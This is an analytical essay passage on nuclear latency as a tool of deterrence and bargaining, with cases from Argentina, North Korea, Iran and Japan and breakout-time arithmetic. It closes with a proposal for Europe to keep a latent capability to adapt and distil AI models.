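An enrichment or reprocessing plant shortens the delay and so raises *d*. It also raises *p*, because the attacker has less time to stop the work. Only seven of the eighteen countries that tried to develop centrifuge enrichment succeeded. They took an average of ten years to build a demonstration plant and fifteen to build a large one. A state that already has a working plant may therefore be more than a decade ahead of one starting from nothing.

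The head start that enrichment or reprocessing plants provide matters less for a rich industrial country. The United States had made little progress on either technology when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and it had a bomb less than four years later. Fuhrmann thinks a highly industrialised state without such plants might now build one in under a year if it made the bomb its top priority. He thinks the plants still matter because they make other governments consider that the state could build a bomb. In the early 1980s Belgium could probably have built one about as fast as Argentina. But Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974, and Fuhrmann finds no sign that anyone worried about a Belgian bomb, while Argentina's active programme worried other countries.

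Fuhrmann adds that such plants are a more convincing signal than a speech because they are expensive and can anger allies. In the 1970s, when South Korea wanted to buy a reprocessing plant from France, the American ambassador urged Washington to make clear that the whole security relationship was at stake. A government that accepts the expense and the risk of angering allies presumably wants to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. This inference is weaker for Japan because domestic bargains have kept Rokkasho going.

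The second condition, restraint, lowers *q*. If an adversary thinks a state will build the bomb whatever happens, it gains nothing by holding back. Fuhrmann calls a programme unrestrained when the country's leaders have decided to build a weapon, have made it a high priority with broad support at home, and do not intend to turn back. Anything short of that counts as restrained, even if it includes some exploration of the idea. A state can show restraint by joining the NPT and obeying it, and by avoiding work that has no civilian use, such as preparing a test site. Restraint is essential only when the threat is to arm, because an adversary that fears a nuclear attack during a war can avoid one by not starting the war, even if the state's programme is unrestrained.

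A latent state is more likely to carry out a threat to build nuclear weapons when the stakes are high. Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, and nobody could have expected Japan to build a bomb in response. But an unnamed official in Japan's defence ministry said he thought Japan would begin building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile, even one without a nuclear warhead, hit Japanese soil.

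### Argentina in 1982

Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982, and a British force sailed to take them back. On 28 May, as the British were advancing, staff at the US National Security Council sent a memorandum to Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser. They warned that if Britain humiliated Argentina, an Argentine nuclear capability would be "virtually guaranteed", and that Brazil would want one too. American officials did not need an explicit threat from Argentina to take this risk into account.

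Argentina only partly met Fuhrmann's conditions. It was working on fissile material, but it did not announce that it had enriched uranium until November 1983, seventeen months after the war ended. During the war, foreign governments could worry about the programme's direction without knowing how far it had got. Evidence of restraint was mixed. Argentina had refused to join the NPT, but nobody has found an order from its military rulers to build a weapon. The stakes were high for those rulers, who had tied their survival to the islands, but lower for the country, since Britain was not threatening the mainland.

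Three days after the memorandum, Ronald Reagan telephoned Margaret Thatcher and urged her to seek a settlement before Argentina was completely defeated. She refused, and Britain fought on and won. The nuclear warning may have had no part in Reagan's call, since he had other reasons to want a settlement, including American relations with the rest of Latin America. At most, Argentina's latency gave the United States one more reason to want one.

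The warning was also wrong. The defeated junta fell, a civilian government took over, and Argentina never built a bomb. This is awkward for the theory because the American officials had found the threat to arm entirely believable. Argentina might have gained some deterrence from a threat it was never going to carry out. The case also suggests that officials' fears are poor evidence of what a latent state would do.

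### What the statistics find

A single war cannot show whether latency usually helps. In *Reaping Rewards*, the main statistical chapter of *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) examines four outcomes after countries acquire latency: fatal military disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences, and the number of American troops in the country.

Fuhrmann explained the test of foreign policy preferences in a December 2024 lecture. The test covers pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010 and uses their votes at the United Nations to measure how similar their foreign policies were. He checked whether two rivals voted more or less alike in the years after one of them gained the ability to enrich or reprocess.

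Fuhrmann used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the voting similarity of two rivals rises by five points after one of them opens an enrichment plant, while that of comparable rivals with no new plant rises by two points over the same period. The method attributes the extra three points to the plant. To make the comparison fairer, he used matching, which pairs cases with similar ones, and weighting, which counts the most similar comparison cases more heavily.

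The result depended on what the latent state was trying to do. When it had a restrained programme, the rivals' foreign policies became 8 to 12 per cent more similar, for at least the first six years. When it was racing for a bomb, they became 10 to 32 per cent less similar. Fuhrmann gave no confidence intervals with these ranges, so they do not show how easily chance could have produced effects this large. The sample is also small, since only 33 countries have ever had the technology. A country with several rivals appears in several pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence.

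For the other outcomes, Fuhrmann reports the direction of the effect but not its size. States with restrained programmes had fewer crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. American allies eventually received more US troops, which he reads as an American effort to reassure them before they armed. States with unrestrained programmes deterred conflict much less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack. He concludes that latency can strengthen deterrence but can also set off conflicts and arms races.

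UN votes are an odd measure of security. A rival may vote with a country more often because it has become friendlier, or because it has changed its mind about an unrelated issue. The findings on crises and fatal disputes bear more directly on whether latency keeps a country safe.

### Whether capable states are simply different

Countries that can enrich uranium tend to be richer than those that cannot, and many have powerful allies or dangerous neighbours. Germany has an enrichment plant and has not been attacked, but it is also in NATO. In a simple comparison of latent states with all others, the effects of wealth and alliances would look like effects of the plants.

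Fuhrmann thinks this problem affects earlier research, including his own 2015 work with Tkach, and doubts that such research can establish cause and effect. His newer design addresses much of the problem. It looks at changes over time, which removes differences that stay constant, such as geography, and uses matching and weighting to reduce differences he can measure. In a separate chapter, *Causes of Nuclear Latency* (2024), he tests which factors are associated with acquiring the technology and examines 22 cases to find out why governments wanted it. Knowing why countries become latent makes it easier to choose fair comparisons.

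The design cannot fully account for other factors that change at the same time as latency. For example, if a neighbour becomes more threatening, an American ally might build an enrichment plant and also receive more American troops, who might have come even without the plant.

The contrast between restrained and unrestrained programmes, which is the most important result, has a similar problem. A government has less reason to race for a bomb if relations with its rival are already improving, so better relations might explain the restraint rather than result from it. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could easily explain some of it.

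Fuhrmann also acknowledges that his data cover what the latent state was doing, while deterrence depends on what its adversaries thought it was doing. Even officials within one government disagree about that. He had planned a mainly statistical book with a few case studies, but ended up treating the statistics as secondary to twenty case studies.

The cases sometimes show officials worrying about a bomb that did not yet exist, as in 1982, but they are weaker evidence that the worry changed a decision. Together with the statistics, they are fair evidence that a restrained latent state can gain some influence, but it remains uncertain how much of its safety comes from latency. The political scientists Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark studied the same question and concluded that latency by itself provides few security benefits.

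### Volpe and the problem of too much capability

Fuhrmann expects a state to gain more influence as it gets closer to a bomb, provided others trust its restraint. Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, thinks getting closer makes that trust much harder to earn. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), he studies how weaker countries use the prospect of a bomb to win concessions from stronger ones, with Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran as his cases.

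A government that demands a concession in this way offers not to build a bomb in return. If it could not build one for decades, it has nothing to offer. If it has nearly finished one, the other side may suspect that it will take the concession and build the bomb anyway. Volpe argues that the best position lies in between, around the point at which a country gains the ability to make fissile material. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* summarises an earlier article in which he argues that a country loses leverage once it can both produce the material and turn it into a weapon, because others then see a bomb as inevitable.

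In the formula above, more capability raises both *p* and *q*, and only the gap between them gives leverage. Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Capability | Chance of arming if refused | Chance of arming anyway | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research reactor and some scientists | 5% | 0% | 5 points |
| A first plant that can make fissile material | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Large plants and a tested weapon design | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

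North Korea best fits this pattern. By 1994 it had a reactor that produced plutonium and a plant to separate it. That October it agreed to freeze both facilities under inspection in return for a United States promise of two modern power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil. The agreement collapsed in 2002 and 2003, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. Soon afterwards North Korean officials showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a jar of plutonium metal and told his group that they had seen the country's deterrent. But a promise to stop now offered less assurance, because North Korea could hide separated plutonium almost anywhere. Later deals were harder to reach and collapsed faster, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

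North Korea does not fit Volpe's argument perfectly. Fuhrmann notes that in the early 1990s the CIA thought there was an even chance that North Korea already had one or two nuclear weapons. The country may therefore have already passed the position Volpe considers best for bargaining when it won its largest concessions. American officials may have accepted this uncertainty because they could at least limit the number of bombs.

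Japan is harder for Volpe's argument to explain if a state's technical stage determines whether others believe its promise not to arm. Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium, yet hardly anyone thinks it is about to build a weapon. Fuhrmann replies to Volpe that states can signal peaceful intentions even at an advanced stage, and Japan's case supports this. But Japan's promise is easy to believe because of its alliance, international inspections and its voters. A state without these would struggle to make its promise believable, even if it sincerely meant to stop.

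Volpe and Fuhrmann disagree partly because they focus on different aims. Volpe is mostly concerned with extracting concessions, which requires the other side to believe that the country will hold back from building a bomb in return. Fuhrmann is mostly concerned with deterring attacks, and a country very close to a bomb may frighten an attacker even if nobody trusts its promises. Being that close might therefore help a country deter attacks but make it harder to win concessions.

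### Which countries could use it now

In April 2025 Fuhrmann used his theory to judge which countries could gain from latency. He considered Poland's prospects bleak because it has no plants that could make fissile material. South Korea was better placed but had done only laboratory-scale work. Belgium, Italy, Norway and Spain once ran larger plants and could regain a good position fairly quickly. Iran had the technology, but some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build a bomb. That belief made its threat to arm ineffective and encouraged calls for an attack. He thought Iran could still try to deter an attack by convincing potential attackers that enough of its programme would survive.

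Germany, the Netherlands and Japan ranked highest in Fuhrmann's assessment. He warned that if Washington welcomed a Japanese bomb, which Donald Trump has endorsed in the past, Japan could no longer win American protection by hinting that it might build one. He thought Japan's latency might work better against China and North Korea. Joe Biden, as vice president, had already used it that way on Japan's behalf, telling Xi Jinping that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight" if China did not help restrain North Korea.

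Fuhrmann returned to these judgements in August 2026, more than a year after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. He kept the theory and its three conditions, and still named Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as particularly well placed to gain leverage from latency. But he now described the path to that leverage as "rocky and uncertain", and suggested that American allies could direct their latent threats at adversaries such as China. All three countries are also US treaty allies, so it is hard to find a case where latency alone kept any of them safe.

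## The view that latency invites attack and imitation

By 2025 Iran had most of what it needed to build a nuclear weapon, and Israel and the United States bombed the country. Critics of latent deterrence think that being close to a bomb tends to invite such attacks, because rivals cannot tell whether a latent state intends to stop short of building one and have little time to find out. They also argue that the state's neighbours will want the same capacity.

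### An old worry about legal stockpiles

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, made the classic statement of this worry in 1976. He and his colleagues had studied the spread of civilian nuclear power for the US government, in a report called *Moving Toward Life in a Nuclear Armed Crowd?* Many governments then expected separated plutonium to become an ordinary reactor fuel. Wohlstetter pointed out that a country could stockpile plutonium under inspection, without breaking any rule, until it was days or hours from a bomb. Inspectors might notice when the country took the material for a weapon, but too late for anyone to act. He concluded that inspections are useful only if they give other governments enough warning to respond, and that some materials are too close to a weapon for that.

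Thirty years later ElBaradei, who had described having the capability without the weapon as the best deterrence, had the same worry. Sagan (2010), a political scientist at Stanford, quotes his October 2006 remarks on "virtual nuclear weapons States", which could turn civilian material into weapons in a very short time. Sagan also warns against exaggerating the number of such states. In 2005 Greenpeace claimed, citing ElBaradei, that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within months, a claim Sagan calls clearly misleading.

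Levite and Dalton think the problem has grown since the NPT's negotiators accepted it. Centrifuges have made enrichment cheaper, and a centrifuge plant is easier to hide than the negotiators imagined. A government can also use the inspectors to advertise its progress, because each time the IAEA confirms how much enriched uranium a country has, it tells the world how close that country is to a bomb.

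Outsiders also cannot easily learn what the government intends. Its leaders may disagree, change their minds, lie, or be undecided. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, add that even a government with no interest in weapons may struggle to prove this to a tense neighbour. Levite and Dalton expect mistakes in both directions. A state may push its threshold programme further to get the attention of rivals who underestimate it, and rivals who overestimate a programme may attack one that would have stopped by itself.

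A short breakout time makes these mistakes more likely. If a country needs a year to produce enough material for a bomb, other governments can spend months on inspections, talks and sanctions, but if it needs only a week, they may have to decide how to respond before they know what is happening.

In practice, though, governments have usually hesitated to attack. Levite and Dalton describe long, inconclusive American debates about stopping China's bomb in the 1950s and 1960s and North Korea's from the late 1980s. Israel's leaders argued for years before attacking Iran. Officials feared that a raid would start a wider war, or would delay the programme only briefly and persuade the other side to build the weapon.

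### Do neighbours copy?

Whitlark and Mehta count 32 countries that have had latent capacity at some time. Ten of them got the bomb, seventeen had a weapons programme but did not get the bomb, and only five never had a programme. In their statistical analysis, alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity help explain which countries acquire the technology, while energy needs generally do not. If rivalry is a cause, one country's enrichment plant gives its rival a reason to want one too.

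They expected other countries to follow Iran's example. By 2019, Iran had kept its enrichment technology under an international deal and had suffered less for its nuclear program than Iraq or Syria, whose facilities Israel had bombed. Saudi Arabia was already showing interest, and its leaders have said they would acquire a bomb if Iran did.

But the long-run record gives little support to the idea that countries copy each other in a wave. In the plant data that Fuhrmann and Tkach published in 2015, the number of countries operating enrichment or reprocessing plants rose during the early Cold War and stayed fairly steady from the early 1970s to 2012. The crowd that Wohlstetter predicted did not form when he expected, perhaps partly because people like him raised the alarm. After India's test in 1974, the main suppliers of nuclear technology agreed to restrict sales of such plants, and the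 United States put pressure on buyers. These measures probably stopped some countries that wanted to copy their neighbours.

### Latent states on average

In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), Mehta and Whitlark tested statistically whether latency, measured by enrichment and reprocessing plants, was associated with a range of military and bargaining outcomes. Latent states were no less likely than others to be targets of violent disputes, and no better at forcing concessions from adversaries. They were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves. Mehta and Whitlark concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence", and predicted that it would do Iran's economy and security more harm than good.

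Two years earlier, Fuhrmann and Tkach had found the opposite about deterrence. In their data for 1945 to 2000, a latent state's yearly risk of becoming another state's target was nearly 40 per cent lower. Some of the disagreement probably comes from what each pair counted. Fuhrmann and Tkach included all militarized disputes, including threats and shows of force, while Mehta and Whitlark looked at violent disputes. Latency might discourage a rival from sending warships as a show of force without stopping one that has decided to fight.

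Averages can also hide opposite effects. Suppose rivals attack 4 per cent of non-latent states in a given period, 2 per cent of latent states with restrained programmes, and 6 per cent of those racing for a bomb. If the two latent groups are the same size, rivals attack 4 per cent of latent states overall, and latency seems to make no difference. Fuhrmann's later work separates these groups, which is the main reason it can show a benefit that Mehta and Whitlark's average does not.

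The sanctions finding does not really contradict Fuhrmann, because sanctions were not among the four outcomes he tested in 2024. A restrained latent state could have fewer crises and still lose American aid. Latency is also linked to sanctions partly because American law since the late 1970s has generally required the government to cut off aid to countries that import enrichment or reprocessing equipment without accepting full inspections.

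Fuhrmann and Tkach at first found that latent states were 77 per cent more likely to start disputes, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for active bomb programmes. That suggests the danger comes from governments that want the bomb, and that the plants alone do little to make a country aggressive.

None of these studies provides much evidence about attacks on nuclear sites, because there have been only a handful of air raids and the data cover thousands of pairs of states. The argument that latency invites attack therefore depends on individual cases, above all Iran.

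### Why 60 per cent is most of the way

The time other governments have to react to an enrichment programme depends heavily on how far it has already enriched its uranium. Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which centrifuges gradually remove. Weapon designers prefer uranium that is about 90 per cent uranium-235, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb.

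Enriching uranium from 60 to 90 per cent takes less than a third of the work of reaching 90 per cent, because most of the unwanted uranium-238 is already gone by 60 per cent.

| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 | Uranium-238 still in it | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 3,515 kg | 3,490 kg | 0% |
| 3.67% (limit in the 2015 deal) | 681 kg | 656 kg | 59% |
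| 20% | 125 kg | 100 kg | 89% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 17 kg | 97% |
| 90% | 28 kg | 3 kg | 100% |

The last column uses the standard measure of enrichment effort, the separative work unit. Splitting *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste takes

*P* × *V*(*p*) + *W* × *V*(*w*) − *F* × *V*(*f*)

units, where *p*, *w* and *f* are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed, and *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). The table assumes that the waste always contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

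On that assumption, producing one bomb's worth of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units. A country in a hurry would leave more usable uranium in the waste. If it started with 49 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium and left waste at 20 per cent, it would need only about 60 units, or roughly 1 per cent of the work required from natural uranium.

The same calculation shows how the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran could aim for a breakout time of at least a year. The deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 old centrifuges, each capable of about 0.9 units a year, and to keep about 200 kilograms of uranium at 3.67 per cent. That stock represented about 950 units of work already done. The centrifuges would have needed about a year to do the remaining 4,400 or so. Starting with 49 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium, they could have finished the work in five days.

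These are minimum times, because they assume that the centrifuges work perfectly and that engineers need no time to rearrange the pipes between them. At the end, the country would have uranium gas, which it would still have to turn into metal and build into a weapon.

### Iran from the deal to the wars

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. American officials had put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Under the deal Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, shut down about two-thirds of its centrifuges and accepted much closer inspection, in exchange for sanctions relief. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and brought back sanctions.

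From the middle of 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one after another. It began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. Published estimates of its breakout time fell quickly. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that Iran could produce material for one bomb in about twelve days, compared with about twelve months in 2018. By May 2025 the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that it would probably take less than a week.

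Those estimates covered only the uranium. The same agency thought Iran was almost certainly not producing nuclear weapons. But Iranian officials did little to reassure anyone. Ali Akbar Salehi, the former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared the country's nuclear achievements to the parts of a car in a February 2024 television interview quoted by Levite and Dalton. He said Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, though each served its own purpose.

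According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán a permitir el* (2026) reports that this could have produced up to about ten devices. At 49 kilograms per device, it would have been enough for nine.

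The day before, the IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran had responded by announcing another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, but Israel began bombing that day. The United States joined on 22 June, striking Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant built under a mountain. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except the new one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A second, broader war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were attacked again.

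The bombing greatly reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but it also left outsiders knowing far less about the programme. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In a confidential report of 13 November, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. It did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Infobae reports that the agency had also lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but none of the other important sites.

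Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in June 2026 that the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was widely thought to still be near Isfahan. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss renewed inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still demanding access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

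Before the attacks, analysts could calculate how many days Iran would need for breakout because inspectors had weighed the uranium and counted the centrifuges. Now nobody outside Iran can give a reliable figure. Breakout may take much longer, since Iran may have few working centrifuges. But if Iran has kept the uranium and has a small hidden plant, it needs to do only about the last 1 per cent of the enrichment work for each bomb.

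### The earlier strikes on Iraq and Syria

Israel had bombed two other countries' nuclear programmes before Iran's. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. In September 2007 they destroyed a reactor that Syria had secretly built in its eastern desert with North Korean help.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the attack on Osirak, long a standard example of a successful preventive strike, pushed Saddam Hussein into a determined secret weapons programme. Before the attack, she argued, Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a clear decision. Afterwards it turned from the reactor to uranium enrichment, which was easier to hide. Foreign governments learned how large this effort was only after the 1991 Gulf War had stopped it.

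Syria, on the other hand, cleared the site and is not known to have tried again. It had depended heavily on North Korea and had little expertise to rebuild with. Four years later it was in a civil war. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, argues that judging such measures only by whether they succeed or fail overlooks dangerous reactions like Iraq's. Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 per cent after the sabotage at Natanz may be another such reaction, although Iran was already expanding its programme.

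The reactors in Iraq and Syria were single buildings above ground, and Israel hit them before they had produced any plutonium. Iran in 2025 had buried plants, thousands of experienced staff and a stock of uranium small enough to move by lorry. A government that attacks early can destroy most of a programme but has to guess what the programme is for, and by the time it has better evidence there may be too much to destroy. Levite and Dalton find that officials tend to reject using force to stop a country from reaching the threshold but keep it as an option to stop the country from crossing it. That is politically understandable, but it delays any attack until force is least likely to work.

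### What to learn from Iran

The simplest conclusion is that Iran's latency failed to deter Israel. In May 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, said that Iran would change its nuclear doctrine if Israel threatened its existence. This was the kind of latent deterrent threat Fuhrmann describes, and Israel attacked thirteen months later.

The history before the attack is less clear. In 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly drew a red line at 20 per cent enrichment. Iran had gone far beyond that by 2021, yet Israel waited another four years, perhaps partly for fear of pushing Iran into building a bomb. Israel also had to reckon with Iran's air defences and with the rockets of Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, but it badly damaged both in the autumn of 2024. Levite and Dalton write that Israel apparently acted because it had concluded that Iran was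 moving beyond the threshold. It is hard to say whether that or the weakening of Iran's defences mattered more. But if the attack became possible because Iran's ordinary defences had collapsed, latency had not been adding much protection.

Another explanation, from Fuhrmann's theory, is that Iran failed the condition of credible restraint. He had warned in April 2025, before the attack, that Israeli and American suspicions were undermining Iran's position. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent had no plausible civilian use in Iran, and no other country without nuclear weapons was making it.

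Yet this explanation makes latency look less useful. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. If they were right, Iran's programme still counted as restrained by Fuhrmann's definition, which depends on whether leaders have decided to build. Israel believed otherwise and bombed the programme. A latent state's safety then depends on what an enemy believes, and that enemy has good reasons to assume the worst. Obvious restraint had not been well rewarded either. Iran kept to the main limits of the 2015 deal for more than two years, and the United States left the deal anyway, although nobody bombed Iran while it was working.

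Other governments may decide that Iran's mistake was to stop short of building a nuclear weapon. Levite and Dalton think Iran's own leaders could reasonably conclude the same when they compare their fate with North Korea's. Iraq and Libya gave up their nuclear programmes. Iraq's government later fell to a foreign invasion, and Libya's fell to a rebellion with foreign air support. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia later invaded it.

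North Korea is a hard model to follow, however. Even before it had a bomb, its artillery within range of Seoul and its border with China made attacking it very dangerous. A country without such protection would have to survive the months between deciding to build a weapon and having one, when its enemies would have the strongest reason to strike. Iran's experience makes a finished weapon look more valuable but also makes trying to get one look more dangerous. It also weakens the reasoning Whitlark and Mehta attributed to would-be imitators in 2019, because Iran's path no longer looks low-risk.

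Of these explanations, the failure of restraint fits the evidence best, if restraint means the kind an enemy will believe. It explains why Iran was attacked and several countries with comparable technology were not. But it also implies that one country could be attacked while another with the same plants and intentions is left alone.

### Why nobody bombed Japan

For decades Japan has had enough plutonium for many bombs, and no country has attacked its nuclear plants or seriously threatened to. The most obvious reason is that an attack on Japan would mean war with the United States. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear-armed ally that would fight for them.

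Japan's rivals also had less reason to attack than Israel had to attack Iran. China and Russia would dislike a Japanese bomb, but they could deter its use with their own large arsenals. Israel is a small country, and its leaders described an Iranian bomb as a threat to its existence.

Openness probably helped as well. Kaplow (2015) finds that, among states pursuing nuclear weapons, those whose treaty memberships suggest strong support for nonproliferation are less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities. Japan has a good treaty record and no known weapons programme. Whitlark, Mehta and Eleonora Mattiacci found that the United States is more likely to offer cooperation to latent states whose programmes are open, and they give Japan after 1972 as an example. They suggest that the United States may use this cooperation to influence what these states do next.

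Even Japan came under some pressure from its own protector, the United States. The Carter administration's attempt to stop the Tokai reprocessing plant in 1977 was a mild case of the coercion that Mehta and Whitlark describe. But Japan has never had a rival like Israel that feared its programme enough to attack it and could do so without fighting a superpower. Japan's long safety is therefore poor evidence about how safe a country with similar technology would be if it had enemies like Iran's.

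## The view that states should keep a latent AI capability

In May 2026, Ward-Jackson and McBride urged European governments to keep a latent AI capability modelled on Japan's nuclear latency. Ward-Jackson is an analyst at the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's policy organisation, and McBride teaches AI and government at Oxford. They worry that Europe will come to depend on American models and then lose access to them.

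Some of that happened a month later. Brookings reports that an American export-control order required the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

### What the proposal asks for

Ward-Jackson and McBride reject two other strategies. One is to build a complete European supply of chips, cloud services and models, which by one estimate would cost $300 billion and take a decade. The other, which they associate with the economist Luis Garicano, is to adopt foreign AI as widely as possible and profit from using it. They think this makes economic sense but leaves Europe with nothing to fall back on. Under AI latency, Europe would keep using the best foreign models while staying able to produce a "good enough"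 substitute quickly.

The proposal has five elements:

1. A permanent laboratory or public body repeatedly adapts and distils leading open-weight models.
2. Governments invest in shared data and in enough computing power, on their own soil, for serious training.
3. Europe trains and keeps specialists in every stage of making a model.
4. Governments buy some open-source AI and practise switching between suppliers.
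5. Members agree in advance what counts as a crisis and when to start building.

Ward-Jackson and McBride do not expect all of Europe to agree, so they suggest a coalition of willing countries, each with a national institution that can already work on open models. They name the Sovereign Tech Agency for Germany, the company Mistral for France, and the government's Incubator for AI or its AI Security Institute for Britain. These institutions have very different starting points. Mistral trains large models, though Brookings notes that it relies increasingly on Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's money. Ward-Jackson and McBride themselves describe the German agency's strength as maintaining software.

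The proposed trigger is an equivalent of Article 5, the NATO clause under which an attack on one ally counts as an attack on all. The proposal's examples of a crisis include sudden export restrictions and a loss of access that affects critical sectors. But Article 5 lets each ally decide what action to take, so members of an AI version could quickly agree that there was a crisis without agreeing on whose chips to use.

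A supplier can also do a lot of damage without meeting the trigger. In *Import Imperatives*, the Carnegie Endowment fellow Anton Leicht separates three risks for countries that import AI: the supplier may keep raising prices, ration access when computing power is short, or cut the country off. Only a cut-off would clearly meet the trigger, so a government that wanted to pressure Europe could stay just below it.

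### Adapting, distilling and training from scratch

The cheapest way to get a substitute is to download an open-weight model and continue its training on local data. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes how SEA-LION, the Singaporean programme that Ward-Jackson and McBride hold up as a model for Europe, adapted two of Nvidia's Nemotron models to Southeast Asian languages. The larger has 120 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion at a time. Its extra training took 32 Nvidia H200 chips just under eight days. Even at a rental price of ten dollars per chip per hour, that would cost about $60,000, although the developers also had to pay staff, prepare data and put the model through a further stage of training.

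A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter in use and each token, or piece of text, in the training data. The larger model trained on 33.5 billion tokens, so the extra training took roughly

6 × 12 billion × 33.5 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

Draft Chinese export rules, described below, use 10²⁶ FLOP as one mark of an advanced model, which is about 40,000 times as much.

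Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. SEA-LION's developers used it in their second stage. The student wrote answers, the teacher scored them token by token, and the student moved towards what the teacher would have chosen. This requires chips to run both models and, above all, a teacher. Nobody can take away an open-weight teacher that runs on the government's own machines. If the teacher is a company's closed model, the student can usually learn only from the text it produces, and the company may object. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic added code to its programming tool in March 2026 to detect Chinese users and combat distillation, though it said it would remove the code. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers*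 (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since tightened their limits on training other models on their outputs.

A crisis that cut Europe off from American models would therefore also deprive it of the best teacher models for distillation. Europe would have to distil from them beforehand, with the companies' permission, or use less capable open-weight models.

Training a model from scratch takes far more chips and time. Noetra, a Japanese consortium developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, more than 800 times as many chips as SEA-LION used. It expects its first major model around fiscal year 2028, and the work will take years instead of days.

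| Route | What the state needs | What happens after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting an open-weight model | Dozens of chips for days or weeks, local data, a skilled team | Existing copies still work, but newer versions may not arrive |
| Distilling from a stronger model | The same, plus access to the teacher and chips to run it | Continues with an open-weight teacher, stops with a closed foreign one |
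| Training from scratch | Thousands of chips or more, very large datasets, experienced researchers, months or years | Continues on chips already installed, but expansion may stop |

### The example of SEA-LION

The SEA-LION programme has learned to switch suppliers. Earlier versions used Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 the programme moved to Alibaba's Qwen, with technical support from Alibaba, according to TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025). In September 2026 it released the versions based on Nvidia's models. Ukraine has similarly chosen Gemma for its national language model, according to a Ukrainian account published by the Tony Blair Institute.

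The adaptation also worked, raising the larger Nvidia-based model's score on SEA-HELM, a test of Southeast Asian language abilities, from 49.30 to 63.44. But an adapted model inherits decisions that its original developer made for other purposes. Nvidia's models divide Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION system did, which makes those languages slower to process and harder to learn. Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer, the part that divides up the text. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, an account of an earlier version of SEA-LION, explains that training a new tokenizer requires a complete pre-training run.

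AI Singapore built SEA-LION to serve languages that foreign developers had neglected. The project is good evidence that a small country can keep a team able to adapt other people's models, but not that such a team could quickly replace the systems that the country's ministries and hospitals use.

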